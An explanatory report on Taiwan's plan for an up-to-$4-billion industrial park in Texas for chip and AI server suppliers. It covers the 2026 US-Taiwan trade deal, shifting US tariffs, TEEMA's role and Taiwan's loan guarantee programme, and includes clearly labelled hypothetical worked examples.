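# Taiwan's plan for a $4 billion industrial park in Texas for chip and AI server suppliers

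## What did Taiwan announce in October 2026?

Taiwan's government and its electronics industry plan to develop an industrial park in Texas for small and medium-sized Taiwanese manufacturers. It would be the first of several such parks in the United States. The tenants would sell parts, materials, equipment or services to chipmakers and server assemblers. They would be following customers such as TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the largest contract maker of advanced chips, and Foxconn (formally Hon Hai Precision Industry), which assembles the AI servers that data centres use to train and run AI models.

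In an interview published by Bloomberg on 16 October 2026, Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the government was planning more than one industrial park in the United States to help smaller suppliers set up there. It would start with a complex in Texas. The government would offer loan guarantees and help firms deal with US federal and local officials over visas and land. Later that day, his ministry, the Ministry of Economic Affairs, said in a statement that each park would cost $2 billion to $4 billion and that private businesses would provide the funding. The Taipei Times reported both the interview and the statement in *Taiwan planning US industrial parks with private funding, government aid* (2026). The US-Taiwan trade and investment agreement of January 2026 (the 2026 trade deal) already provides for industrial parks of this kind.

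Kung also said the supply chain in Texas would be open to American firms and local workers, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Taiwan raising $4 billion to build industrial park in Texas*. The remark leaves unclear whether American companies could rent space in the park on the same terms as Taiwanese ones, or would mainly trade with its tenants.

The ministry's partner is the Taiwan Electrical and Electronic Manufacturers' Association (TEEMA), which already has a programme of overseas "science parks". Its chairman is Young Liu, who also chairs Foxconn (CNA, *劉揚偉：TEEMA科學園區招商3大產業 美國最快年底明朗*, 2026), although the Taipei Times gives his TEEMA post as chair of the Supervisory Committee. Liu therefore leads both the association that is to raise the money and one of the companies whose suppliers the park would serve. In July 2026 he set three aims for the TEEMA parks: roughly equal treatment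 for firms of every size, a single office in each park to deal with the local government, and facilities like those in Taiwan (CNA, *劉揚偉：TEEMA科學園區助中小企業海外發展 盼達3目標*, 2026).

### From wafer to packaged chip

TSMC makes chips that other companies design. Nvidia, for example, designs AI processors and has TSMC produce them. The chip industry usually calls this kind of contract manufacturer a foundry.

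Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 30 centimetres across. A factory called a fab turns wafers into chips. Its machines coat the wafer with thin films, print a circuit pattern on them with light, and etch away the material the pattern leaves uncovered. They repeat this many times, until the wafer carries a grid of finished chips. A packaging plant then cuts the wafer apart and mounts each chip on a base with electrical contacts, so that it can go onto a circuit board.

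AI processors need a more elaborate last step, called advanced packaging, because they exchange so much data with their memory that ordinary circuit-board wiring would slow them down. The plant sets the processor and its memory chips close together on a shared layer of very fine wiring so that they work as one unit. TSMC's best-known method is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which Kung mentioned in July 2026 when defending the scale of chipmaking in Taiwan. He said in TaiwanPlus' *Trump Predicts US Will Return to Dominate Global Chip Production* that TSMC's expansion in Taiwan came to 16 facilities, including CoWoS plants.

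Small suppliers are involved at every stage. A fab uses gases and chemicals around the clock, and its machines need spare parts, cleaning and repair. Some suppliers are large companies, such as GlobalWafers, which is to provide silicon wafers for TSMC's US fabs, according to Taiwan News. Many others are small firms that grew within a short drive of the Taiwanese fabs they serve, and they would find it hardest to move to another continent.

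TSMC's main American site is in Phoenix, Arizona. *Taiwan Is Planning $4 Billion Industrial Parks in Texas for Nvidia's Suppliers* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company added $100 billion to its Arizona plans in July 2026, bringing its planned US investment to $265 billion. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, has said the company builds abroad mainly to meet customer demand, though Michigan Public (2025) adds that politics have also shaped its choices.

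### From chip to AI server

Foxconn and its competitors build packaged AI chips into machines that data centres can use. They too are contract manufacturers, but they assemble finished electronics, mostly from parts they buy.

To build an AI server, the assembler mounts processors and memory on circuit boards and fits the boards into a metal chassis with power supplies, cooling and network connections. Workers then install the servers in a rack, a tall cabinet with its own power, cooling and cabling, and test the whole as one system, a stage the industry calls rack integration. Cluster integration joins many racks into a single large computer. According to *台廠伺服器進德州 投資逾70億美元* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the market research firm TrendForce, Foxconn has six plants in Houston and concentrates in Texas on rack and cluster integration.

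The small suppliers in this chain make power supplies, cooling systems, circuit boards, connectors and chassis. Ehsan argues that placing them near the American assembly plants would cut shipping time and exposure to tariffs. An assembler with plenty of processors still cannot ship a server that lacks a cheaper part, such as a connector or cooling component. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on an earnings call in August 2026 that the company's "entire supply chain is challenged".

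Nvidia's plans link the Arizona and Texas operations. In April 2025 it commissioned a million square feet of production space in the two states from TSMC, Foxconn and Wistron, another Taiwanese server maker (Blackman, 2025, *Nvidia appoints Taiwanese trio to make AI infrastructure in US*). TVBS News also lists the chip packaging and testing companies Amkor and Siliconware Precision Industries as partners. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Phoenix, and the server makers assemble systems in Texas. Wistron opened its first US factory, a $700 million plant in Fort Worth, in July 2026. The plant was the first in the country to mass-produce systems built around Nvidia's GB300, which combines general-purpose and AI processors.

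Ehsan places the park between the Arizona fabs and the server assemblers, but it would be much closer to the assemblers. Phoenix is well over 1,000 kilometres from Houston or Fort Worth. A maker of server chassis would have customers nearby from the start, but a firm that cleans parts for TSMC's fabs would be far from them unless TSMC also builds in Texas. The cleaning firm could still seek work from chipmakers that already run fabs in the state, such as Samsung and Texas Instruments.

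### What the $4 billion refers to

Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that Taiwan is raising "at least $4 billion" through TEEMA to build a park in Texas. But the ministry's statement gives a range of $2 billion to $4 billion for each park, as does Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan plans U.S. industrial parks with private funding, government aid* (2026). Ehsan puts the first complex at up to $4 billion.

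The reports differ on whether $4 billion is a minimum or a maximum. "Up to about $4 billion" is the safer description of the Texas park, because the ministry's statement is better evidence than a second-hand summary of an interview. The reports could both be right if "at least $4 billion" refers to a programme of two or more parks, since two parks at the bottom of the ministry's range would cost $4 billion together. But Tom's Hardware gives the figure for the Texas park alone, and the ministry's statement does not resolve the discrepancy.

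The ministry described private funding with government assistance, and Ehsan names TEEMA as the body that should raise the money. Public money could still be at risk through the loan guarantees, under which the government would back part of a supplier's bank debt rather than pay for the park. The headline's wording, "Taiwan is raising $4 billion", is also imprecise because it could suggest that the money comes from a government budget or a sovereign fund.

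The Taipei Times' report on the announcement mentions no investors and no money already raised. Until TEEMA discloses some, the $4 billion is best read as an upper estimate of the first park's cost, and roughly what the association would have to raise.

It is also unclear whether the ministry's range covers only the developer's share or includes the tenants' factories. A developer typically pays for land, roads, and power and water connections, and sometimes for standard factory buildings, while tenants pay for their own machinery. If the range covers only the developer's share, the total investment in a full park would be higher. If it includes the tenants' factories, much of the $4 billion would depend on decisions that individual suppliers have not yet made. Either way, the sum is small compared with the projects it would support, at about 1.5 percent of TSMC's planned US investment.

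### What is settled and what is open

According to the minister or the ministry, the government supports more than one park in the United States, Texas comes first, TEEMA is the partner, and the money is to come from business. These are statements of policy, and Ehsan calls the whole plan a statement of intent. The government has not said how many American parks it wants.

The most important unconfirmed report is that land in Texas has already been secured. When journalists asked about it, the ministry neither confirmed nor denied it and said it would give details later. "Secured" could mean anything from a completed purchase to an option or a preliminary understanding with a landowner, and a supplier deciding whether to move would need to know which.

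Ehsan reports that Nvidia, TSMC and Foxconn had made no commitment to the parks when the plan was announced, although coverage of it mentions all three prominently. The announcement named no participating suppliers, customer contracts or schedule. Liu's position at TEEMA gives Foxconn a close connection to the project, but it does not oblige Foxconn to invest in the park or buy from its tenants. TSMC has discussed Texas only on its own behalf. On an earnings call on 15 October, the day before the announcement, its management discussed locations outside Arizona and said "And Texas is one", but announced no investment.

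In June 2026, Liu said that plans for parks in Arizona and Texas could become clear by the end of the year at the earliest, with the aim of carrying them out within a year. CNA's *經長：TEEMA海外園區首選波蘭 拚年底進軍美墨* (2026) reports that a week later Kung hoped to settle the American and Mexican locations by the end of the year. Both were speaking about choosing and preparing sites, and neither said when a supplier could start production in Texas.

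TEEMA has made a firmer commitment in Poland. By late June the association had chosen a 150-hectare site at Miękinia for suppliers of AI servers and electric vehicles, with construction due to start before the end of 2026. The Polish government had put NT$3.2 billion (roughly $100 million) into infrastructure there, according to 三立新聞網's *確定了！電電公會拍板 首座台波科技園區正式啟動* (2026). The Texas announcement, four months later, had a higher profile and included a price range, but no town, site area or construction date. TEEMA was also recruiting tenants for its parks by July, though it held that month's briefing together with a forum on investment in Mexico, according to CNA's *電電公會推TEEMA科學園區 21日招商論壇聚焦墨西哥* (2026).

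### Developments since the announcement

Most of the Texas news in the following weeks concerned companies building their own facilities. In *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion*, Wang (2026) counted about $2.9 billion in factory-related purchases and investment plans in Texas that eight Taiwanese electronics manufacturers had disclosed since January 2024. At the end of November, 林 gave TrendForce's figure of more than $7 billion for just five companies, including Foxconn and Wistron. The totals probably differ because Wang counted disclosed transactions and plans, while TrendForce added up investment pledges. Neither total measures money raised for the Texas park.

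TSMC's interest in Texas also became more specific. In late September, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Texas Expansion That Could Top US$265B* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that the company was considering a major expansion beyond Arizona. By 30 November, according to 林, TSMC was assessing whether to build a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, north-west of Houston. The project would be TSMC's own, but it would give the company's suppliers a TSMC fab to serve in Texas, where there is now none.

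Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, gave something of an update on the park on 17 November, after a visit to Houston. 高 (2026) reports in *再訪美國德州 林佳龍：推動「台美聯合艦隊」、協助企業拓展布局* that Lin spoke of combining industrial parks with "Taiwan Tower", a project to give Taiwanese firms help with recruitment, finance, law and logistics in one place. Lin had discussed the tower with Houston's mayor in May 2025, on a trip during which TEEMA signed an economic cooperation agreement with a Texas business chamber. On the November trip he also toured Taiwanese companies already in the state, including Foxconn and King Slide, which makes the rails that hold servers in their racks. Some component makers, such as King Slide, have therefore reached Texas without a park.

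Lin described the parks as future work and named no site, tenants or opening date. As of mid-November 2026, the Texas park was still being planned and its land was unconfirmed. Kung had set a target of choosing locations by the end of the year.

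## Where did the plan come from?

Taiwan's economics ministry began promoting industrial parks abroad in May 2024, more than two years before it announced the Texas park. In January 2026 Taiwan and the United States wrote the idea of American parks into a trade deal. The government and TEEMA then spent much of the year considering sites in Texas and Arizona.

### The overseas parks of 2024

J.W. Kuo became economics minister in May 2024, after chairing Topco Group, which supplies materials and equipment to chipmakers. At the end of that month he proposed an industrial park of more than 50 hectares on the Japanese island of Kyushu, where TSMC was to operate two fabs. Taiwanese manufacturers had used industrial zones abroad before, but host governments, such as those of the Philippines and Vietnam, had built those zones. The Taipei Times reported that Kuo wanted Taiwan's own government to help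 smaller firms move, mainly by solving administrative problems.

The parks were to follow TSMC to Japan, the United States and Germany, and the ministry expected 10 to 15 percent of the supply chain's capacity to move with them. *Taiwan Ministry of Economic Affairs Reportedly Eyeing on Establishing a Semiconductor Park* (TrendForce, 2024), which relays a Taiwanese newspaper report, adds that the ministry was considering using state-owned companies or a new development company to remove obstacles, and that it planned a single office to help firms set up plants faster. Young Liu's aims for the TEEMA parks still include the single office, but the state developer has been dropped because an industry association is now to raise the money.

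Asked in May 2024 about an American park, Kuo said Texas might be the best location but was short of talent, and he mentioned Mexico as another option. TSMC was then planning three fabs in Arizona and none in Texas, so the ministry was already considering places that were not next to a TSMC plant.

By July 2024 the ministry had selected locations in the Czech Republic, Japan and the United States, and Kuo expected the American park to come first. In an interview reported by the Taipei Times, he called tax the most important issue for Taiwanese firms there and said he had raised it with American officials. The issue was still unresolved in January 2026, when Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun again urged Washington to conclude an agreement against double taxation, according to Taiwan Today, a government news outlet. Kuo also predicted that Donald Trump, if elected that November, would probably raise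 tariffs. He argued that bringing suppliers to the United States along with TSMC could offset the effect.

Kuo was right about the tariffs but wrong about the order of the parks. The first TEEMA park to get a site was in Poland, which was not among his three locations. Kung Ming-hsin had taken over the ministry by January 2026. In an update on the association's parks that June, Liu discussed Poland, the United States and India, where TEEMA was studying the market. It is unclear whether the ministry has dropped the Kyushu and Czech sites or still intends to develop them.

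### The terms of the 2026 trade deal

The deal consists of a memorandum of understanding on investment, signed on 15 January 2026, and the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, signed on 12 February. The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) signed them. These offices do the work of embassies because the two governments have no diplomatic relations. The full text of the February agreement is public. The main source for the memorandum is the U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*. Neither side released the memorandum's text in January, as the law firm Thompson Hine noted in *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade Investment* (2026).

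The fact sheet lists these main terms:

- Taiwanese semiconductor and technology companies will make new direct investments of at least $250 billion in the United States, in advanced semiconductors, energy and AI.
- Taiwan will provide credit guarantees of at least $250 billion to support additional investment by Taiwanese companies and help build a full chip supply chain in the United States.
- The two sides will establish industrial parks in the United States.
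- The US "reciprocal" tariff, the general import duty that Trump introduced in 2025, will total no more than 15 percent on Taiwanese goods. The rate had been 20 percent.

The $250 billion of direct investment depends on companies' decisions. Cheng, who led the negotiations, said the memorandum set no deadline and left the timing to them. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear whether the total included the $165 billion TSMC had already pledged. If it does, TSMC's American plans, which have since grown to $265 billion, exceed the target on their own. If only investment announced after the deal counts, as the word "new" in the fact sheet suggests, TSMC accounts for $100 billion. The Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026) reported that in September the ministry described $20 billion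 of planned investment by Taiwanese companies, on top of an earlier $35 billion. Most of the $20 billion was to come from chip companies, their suppliers and AI server businesses.

The two sides have described the guarantees differently. The American fact sheet gives $250 billion as a minimum, which would commit Taiwan's taxpayers to a certain level of risk, while FTV News' *台美關稅談判4大目標全壘打! 賴總統肯定談判團隊* (2026) gives it as the maximum, which would limit that risk. The National Development Council, the government's planning agency, has since launched the guarantee programme.

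Taiwanese officials call the combination of company investment and state guarantees the "Taiwan model". FTV News says it differs from Japan's $550 billion deal and South Korea's $350 billion deal because Taiwanese companies do not have to choose projects from a US government list. The funding plan for the Texas park fits this model.

#### How the 15 percent works

Most imports already carry a normal duty, the most-favoured-nation rate, which varies by product. The 15 percent tariff in the February agreement includes that duty. An importer would pay another 11 percent on a product with a normal duty of 4 percent, and nothing extra on a product whose normal duty is already 15 percent or more. If the tariff were "stacked", or added on top of the normal duty, the total for the first product would be 19 percent.

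Taiwan also obtained exemptions for more than 2,000 products. President Lai Ching-te said these would lower the average tariff to 12.33 percent, according to The Standard's *US, Taiwan finalize deal to cut tariffs, boost purchases of US goods*.

#### The clause on industrial parks

Article 6.1 of the agreement between AIT and TECRO commits Taiwan to collaborate with the American authorities on "one or more science and industrial parks" in the United States. Taiwan must also make administrative and regulatory approvals easier for Taiwanese investors. AIT must coordinate with local authorities in "seeking land and infrastructure support as well as tax advantages" for the parks.

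A single park would satisfy the clause, which sets no location, size, budget or deadline. The American side must help look for land and tax breaks but need not provide them, and a Texas county could decline to offer either. The clause does not mention visas, although Kung offered in October to help suppliers obtain them.

The clause also gives the parks a different emphasis from the one Kung described. It names training and joint research, though it allows other activities. The focus on manufacturing comes from the January memorandum. In it, Taiwan promised to help establish parks and industry clusters that would substantially increase American production in important high-tech sectors, according to the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. A park of parts factories would suit the memorandum better than the clause, but neither rules it out.

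### Duty-free imports for companies that build chip capacity

The deal also covers duties under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows the US president to restrict imports on national security grounds. If the United States imposes such duties on Taiwanese semiconductors, a company building chip capacity in the US may import up to 2.5 times its planned capacity duty-free during the approved construction period, and pays a reduced rate on imports above that limit. Once the project is complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times the new capacity.

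Suppose a Taiwanese chipmaker plans to build an American fab that can process 240,000 wafers a year, and it already ships chips from 700,000 wafers a year to American customers. While it builds the fab, it may import the chips from 600,000 wafers a year duty-free (2.5 × 240,000). It pays the reduced rate on chips from the other 100,000. If the chips on each wafer are worth $10,000 and the full duty is 25 percent, the allowance saves the company $1.5 billion a year.

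When the fab opens, the allowance drops to 360,000 wafers (1.5 × 240,000), but the company can now make 240,000 in the United States, so it can still supply American customers with 600,000 duty-free. The formula lets a company replace imports with American production without losing duty-free supply, and it gives the company a large benefit before the fab has produced anything. These figures are invented, and the fact sheet does not specify whether officials would measure capacity in wafers, chips or dollars.

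#### Could small suppliers use it?

Most of the suppliers probably could not use the allowance. The fact sheet limits it to companies that build "new U.S. semiconductor capacity" or complete "new chip production projects". A Texas factory that makes server chassis, power supplies or spare parts for chipmaking machines adds no chip capacity, so it has no capacity figure to multiply by 2.5. A firm that packages chips has a stronger claim, because packaging is a stage of chip production. A maker of blank wafers is harder to classify. The published summaries of the memorandum do not resolve either case.

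Some suppliers could benefit from other parts of the deal. According to the USTR, the memorandum promises Taiwan preferential treatment in the Section 232 investigation of both chips and chipmaking equipment. TVBS News' *Taiwan 1st nation eligible for U.S. duty-free quotas* (2026) reports that the preference also covers semiconductor "derivatives". An equipment maker might therefore pay a lower tariff rate than its foreign competitors even without its own import allowance.

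Washington has worded the exemptions to a separate tariff more broadly. In August 2026 Trump imposed a 15 percent duty, due to take effect on 4 December, on polysilicon (the raw material for silicon wafers) and related products. *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff* (Chuang, 2026) reports that exemptions are available to "semiconductor-related firms" with investments in the United States. Similar wording in a chip tariff could exempt materials suppliers that make no chips.

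The tariff advantage would be simpler for most tenants of the Texas park. Goods made in Texas for a Texas customer do not cross the border, so no import duty applies to them. Tenants would still pay any duty on the materials and components they imported.

#### A tariff that is still mostly a threat

Companies have had little need for the allowance so far. In January 2026 the United States imposed a 25 percent Section 232 duty on a narrow group of advanced logic chips, but exempted imports for use in American data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, calculates that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of the year almost entirely free of the duty. By August the exemption was under discussion.

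A broader chip tariff has been pending all year. In June Cheng said she had asked the United States to settle Taiwan's duty-free quotas and exemption list before imposing one, and that until then, "the later the better", according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in September that a broad tariff was coming and would exempt companies committed to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. He did not explain how much a small firm would have to build to qualify, or whether renting space in a park would count.

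### What has happened to the deal since

On 20 February, eight days after the signing, the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise a president to impose tariffs, Focus Taiwan reported. Trump had used that law to impose his reciprocal tariffs, including the one on Taiwan that the February agreement was meant to reduce. The agreement defines Taiwan's 15 percent rate by reference to the executive order that created those tariffs, so the ruling left its formula with no tariff to apply to.

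The administration has since replaced the tariffs with new ones under other laws. It first used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a temporary duty for up to 150 days. Trump announced a worldwide rate of 15 percent, but by early March the government had imposed only 10 percent. Focus Taiwan pointed out that Taiwanese exporters were then paying less than the 12.33 percent average their government had negotiated.

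In July the administration turned to Section 301 of the same act, which permits duties in response to unfair foreign trade practices. The first of these tariffs, based on an investigation into forced labour, covers 60 economies. The rate for certain Taiwanese goods has been 10 percent since 24 July, including the normal duty, according to CNA's *美國301條款關稅 鄭麗君：台灣10%不疊加最惠國稅率* (2026). Cheng warned that the rate was not final and would depend on a second investigation, into whether Taiwan and other economies have too much manufacturing capacity.

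That investigation covered 16 major trading partners, and the United States published its findings on 25 November. It proposed a 15 percent tariff for Taiwan, again including the normal duty. This is the lowest rate proposed, and it would also apply to Japan and South Korea, according to *美301產能調查出爐 對台關稅適用15%不疊加* (郭, 2026). Taiwan's government expects to keep its exemptions for 2,232 products. The United States is due to finalize the rate in early 2027.

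| Period | Legal basis | General US tariff on Taiwanese goods |
|---|---|---|
| Before the January 2026 deal | Emergency powers act | 20 percent |
| Agreed in January and February 2026 | Emergency powers act | 15 percent, including the normal duty |
| By early March 2026 | Section 122 | 10 percent |
| From 24 July 2026 | Section 301, forced labour | 10 percent on certain goods, including the normal duty |
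| Proposed in November 2026 | Section 301, excess capacity | 15 percent, including the normal duty |

If the proposal stands, Taiwan will return to the tariff rate it negotiated in January. The United States could have chosen a higher rate without breaking the agreement, because Article 7.4 lets each side impose additional tariffs to counter unfair trade practices or protect its security.

Taiwan's government has not yet submitted the deal to the legislature for approval. On 26 November, Cheng said the cabinet would send lawmakers the agreement and the text of the memorandum together, once the United States had completed its tariff procedure and Taiwan had confirmed its 15 percent tariff rate, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. That makes a vote before 2027 unlikely. The opposition had a majority in the legislature when Taiwan signed the agreement, so approval is not assured. The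 two sides will not have to sign again, according to 三立新聞網's *美國301關稅是什麼？*.

The clause on industrial parks is therefore not yet in force. TEEMA does not need it to buy land in Texas, and the government has set up its loan guarantees without waiting for the vote. But for now, the United States has no binding duty to help the park find land, infrastructure and tax breaks. The tariff changes have also made the benefit of moving harder to calculate. A supplier that exports $10 million of goods a year to the United States would save $2 million in duty by making them there at a 20 percent rate, but $1 million at 10 percent. It would have to choose a factory site without knowing which rate will apply when the factory opens.

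### The search for American sites

TEEMA signed a cooperation agreement with a Texas business chamber in May 2025, before the trade deal. The trade deal gave the government a reason to look for land as well.

In May 2026 the National Development Council was assessing Houston and three unnamed locations in Arizona for parks under the "Taiwan model", according to AI News' *Taiwan Model to Establish Industrial Parks in US*, a machine-written summary of a CNA report. TSMC hoped that suppliers of raw materials and equipment would move in, but American rules on chemicals were an obstacle.

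On 12 June the government held a signing ceremony for the guarantee programme, and Cheng said the programme could start taking applications in July, Focus Taiwan reported. Liu and Kung made their year-end forecasts for the American sites later that month.

Until Kung put Texas first in October, officials and TEEMA had generally mentioned the state together with Arizona. Houston was the only Texas location in the council's May review, which makes it the most likely area for the park, but the October announcement did not name it. The government has not said whether any of the three Arizona locations will host a later park.

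## Who would pay for the park, and how would it be run?

In October 2026, the Ministry of Economic Affairs described a model in which private businesses would pay for the Texas park and Taiwan's government would assist them. TEEMA would find the investors. Suppliers that moved in would pay for their own factories, partly with bank loans that the government helps guarantee. The park's own finances are unclear, although the rules for the guarantees are fairly clear.

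### From raising money to opening factories

An industrial park developer normally raises capital, buys land, prepares the site and then leases or sells space to manufacturers. Official statements cover only some of these steps for the Texas park. Steps marked "inferred" in the table are based on usual industry practice.

| Step | What would happen in Texas | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Raising capital | Private businesses provide $2 billion to $4 billion for each park | Announced |
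| | TEEMA collects the money | Reported |
| Acquiring land | The government helps suppliers deal with US officials over land | Announced |
| | The organisers have already secured a site | Reported, but unconfirmed by the ministry |
| Preparing the site | The developer builds roads, power and water connections, and perhaps factory shells (finished buildings without equipment) | Inferred |
| Finding tenants | The developer leases or sells plots and buildings to suppliers | Inferred |
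| Equipping factories | Tenants borrow from banks | Inferred |
| | The government offers guarantees on their loans | Announced |

TEEMA's role is not fully settled either. Ehsan and Tom's Hardware both describe the association as the fundraiser, but the Taipei Times reports the ministry as saying the government would work with TEEMA to promote the parks, which is a looser role.

There is no public information on who would own the developer or what return it would offer investors. TEEMA is a trade association, so it would probably set up a separate company to hold the land and the debt, and sell shares in it. American officials seem to have expected a body of this kind. At the 2025 APEC summit, they promised Taiwan's delegation help with land, workforce, taxes and visas if Taiwan formed a team to develop industrial parks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan to Export TSMC-Built "Science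 Park Model" to the U.S*.

The rent would depend partly on who owned the park. Any return for investors would have to come mostly from the tenants, and the plan is meant for small firms. As a hypothetical example, if a park cost $2 billion, its investors wanted 8 percent a year, and 100 suppliers rented space, the tenants would have to pay $160 million a year, or an average of $1.6 million each, before maintenance and local taxes. Foxconn or another large customer might accept a lower return because it would gain from having its suppliers nearby, while a pension fund or property investor would not have that reason to charge less. But the customer would then be the landlord of firms that also depend on it for orders.

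The developer could sell plots instead of leasing them. It would get its money back sooner, but each supplier would need more capital at the start. Leasing would make it cheaper for a small firm to move in, but would leave the developer with the cost of any empty buildings.

### How the loan guarantees work

The guarantees Kung offered in October almost certainly come from the programme the government created to meet its $250 billion pledge in the 2026 trade deal, which covers Taiwanese investment anywhere in the United States. Kung did not name the programme. Global Trade Alert's *Chinese Taipei* (2026), an entry in a database of trade measures, dates the official announcement to 7 May 2026 and classes the programme as likely to be harmful to trade. Companies have been able to apply since 31 July.

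The main rules are as follows:

- **Guaranteed share.** The programme covers up to 50 percent of a loan.
- **Fee.** The borrower's circumstances determine the fee and the size of the guarantee, E.SUN Bank said in CNA's *玉山銀行參與「企業投資美國融資保證機制」2,500萬美元 助攻台商赴美佈局* (2026).
- **Eligible firms.** Bank SinoPac, another lender, listed Taiwanese companies, foreign companies under Taiwanese control, firms in the semiconductor and electronics supply chains, and other approved projects in CNA's *永豐銀行出資2,500萬美元 參與國發會「企業投資美國融資保證機制」* (2026). The American subsidiary of a Taiwanese parts maker should therefore qualify.
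- **Permitted uses.** Borrowers can spend the money on factories, machinery, working capital and the development of industrial clusters.
- **Limit per company.** Yeh Chun-hsien, who heads the National Development Council, said in March that the government would cap borrowing by any one company so that it did not crowd out others, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. The size of the cap is unclear.

A dedicated fund backs the guarantees. The council briefed 38 financial institutions on the plan in March, and 15 banks signed letters of intent on 12 June. They pledged $575 million, and the National Development Fund, a government investment fund, added $800 million, according to CNA's *企業赴美融保機制首期募資13.75億美元 15家銀行參與* (2026). The $1.375 billion total exceeded the government's target of just over $1.2 billion, and 鍾 (2026), in *優於預期！15家銀行參與 投資美國融資保證籌資13.75億美元*, called the result better than expected.

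The fund can guarantee up to 20 times its own capital, on the assumption that only a small share of borrowers will default. Each guarantee covers at most half of a loan, so total lending can be twice the amount guaranteed. On this basis, the council expects the first phase to support $55 billion of loans, according to CNA's *投資美國融資保證受理申請 首期帶動550億美元融資* (2026). The government plans to raise $6.25 billion for the fund over five phases.

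| | First phase | All five phases |
|---|---|---|
| Capital in the fund | $1.375 billion | $6.25 billion |
| Guarantees, at 20 times capital | $27.5 billion | $125 billion |
| Loans, if half of each is guaranteed | $55 billion | $250 billion |

The last row shows that Taiwan is counting the loans towards its $250 billion pledge. The guarantees themselves would total half that amount, well below the minimum in the American fact sheet. The two governments could therefore still disagree about whether the programme is large enough.

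Banks could contribute $25 million, $50 million or $75 million. Bank of Taiwan chose the highest amount, which allows it to lend up to $7.17 billion, according to CNA's *響應企業投資美國融資保證機制 臺銀出資7,500萬美元* (2026). That is 13 percent of the $55 billion, the same as its share of the banks' contributions, so lending limits appear to be proportional to contributions. If so, a bank that put in $25 million, such as E.SUN, could lend about $2.4 billion. Under the March proposal, banks would pay a fifth of their pledge at the start and the rest as they approved loans.

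These sums describe lending capacity and don't show how much the banks have lent since July, to suppliers or anyone else. E.SUN has at least moved closer to possible borrowers, as Taiwan's financial regulator allowed it in May to turn its Dallas office into a full branch.

#### A worked example of a default

Suppose a cooling-parts supplier borrows $20 million from a bank to equip a factory in the Texas park, and a guarantor covers 80 percent of the loan. (The real programme covers at most 50 percent.) The bank lends its own money. If the supplier repays the loan, the guarantor pays nothing and keeps its fee.

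Instead, the supplier loses its main customer and defaults before repaying any of the loan. The bank sells the machinery and recovers $8 million, which leaves a shortfall of $12 million. The guarantor bears 80 percent of the shortfall, or $9.6 million, and the bank bears the other $2.4 million.

| Guaranteed share of the loan | Guarantor loses | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $12 million |
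| 50 percent, the programme's maximum | $6 million | $6 million |
| 80 percent, hypothetical | $9.6 million | $2.4 million |

The guarantee protects the bank. The supplier normally still owes the debt, and its owners can lose whatever they put into the factory.

A bank that bears half of any loss has good reason to check a borrower's customers and collateral before it lends. This protects the fund, but it also limits how much the guarantee helps a small firm that has no American orders yet. The bank might refuse that firm a loan if the guarantee covers 50 percent of the loss but approve it if the guarantee covers 80 percent.

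The example assumes that the bank and the guarantor share the recovered $8 million in proportion to their stakes. If the bank kept all of it under a 50 percent guarantee, the guarantor would lose $10 million and the bank $2 million. It is unclear which method Taiwan's programme uses.

#### What taxpayers could lose

Taiwan's taxpayers are exposed mainly through the National Development Fund. The fund's $800 million contribution is meant to share lending risk with the banks, according to *Taiwan fund launches US$800M guarantee plan for US investment* (Chuang, 2026). It makes up 58 percent of the first-phase capital. If losses are shared in proportion to contributions, the fund would bear about $3.5 million of the guarantor's $6 million loss in the 50 percent case, and the 15 banks would bear the rest.

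The public share is higher in practice because the state owns some of the banks. Bank of Taiwan's $75 million brings the public part of the fund to at least 64 percent. When a state bank makes the loan, the public also bears the half that the programme does not cover. The government intends to reduce its own share of the fund gradually, and its long-term goal is to match private financial institutions one to one.

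A severe downturn could use up the whole fund. If the banks lent the full $55 billion, borrowers defaulted on a tenth of it, and the banks recovered half of the defaulted amount, the loss would be $2.75 billion. The programme's half would be $1.375 billion, all of its capital. It is unclear whether the government would then have to add more money. Defaults on this scale would be unusual in a varied group of borrowers, but many of these companies sell to the same few chipmakers and AI server assemblers, so a fall in spending on data centres would hurt many of them at once.

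The park's tenants would account for little of this risk. If 100 suppliers each borrowed $20 million, their loans would total $2 billion, less than 4 percent of the first phase.

The developer could be a larger risk. The permitted uses include industrial clusters, so a Taiwanese company building the park might qualify for a guarantee of its own. If it borrowed $2 billion with half of the loan guaranteed, $1 billion of the programme's $1.375 billion in capital would depend on one borrower. The cap on borrowing by a single company may rule this out. If it does not, describing the park as privately funded would need a major caveat.

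### What TEEMA wants its parks to offer

Young Liu's three aims for the TEEMA parks address disadvantages that small manufacturers face abroad. The first is to give firms of every size roughly the same terms. A company the size of TSMC can negotiate its own land price, power supply and tax breaks because it brings thousands of jobs, while a firm with 50 employees usually takes the terms it is offered. If the park negotiated once for all its tenants, the small firm could get better terms.

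Liu has not said whether equal terms would include rent. He chairs Foxconn, and other Taiwanese server makers, such as Wistron, also have factories in Texas. Their suppliers will want to know whether they would get the same terms as Foxconn's suppliers.

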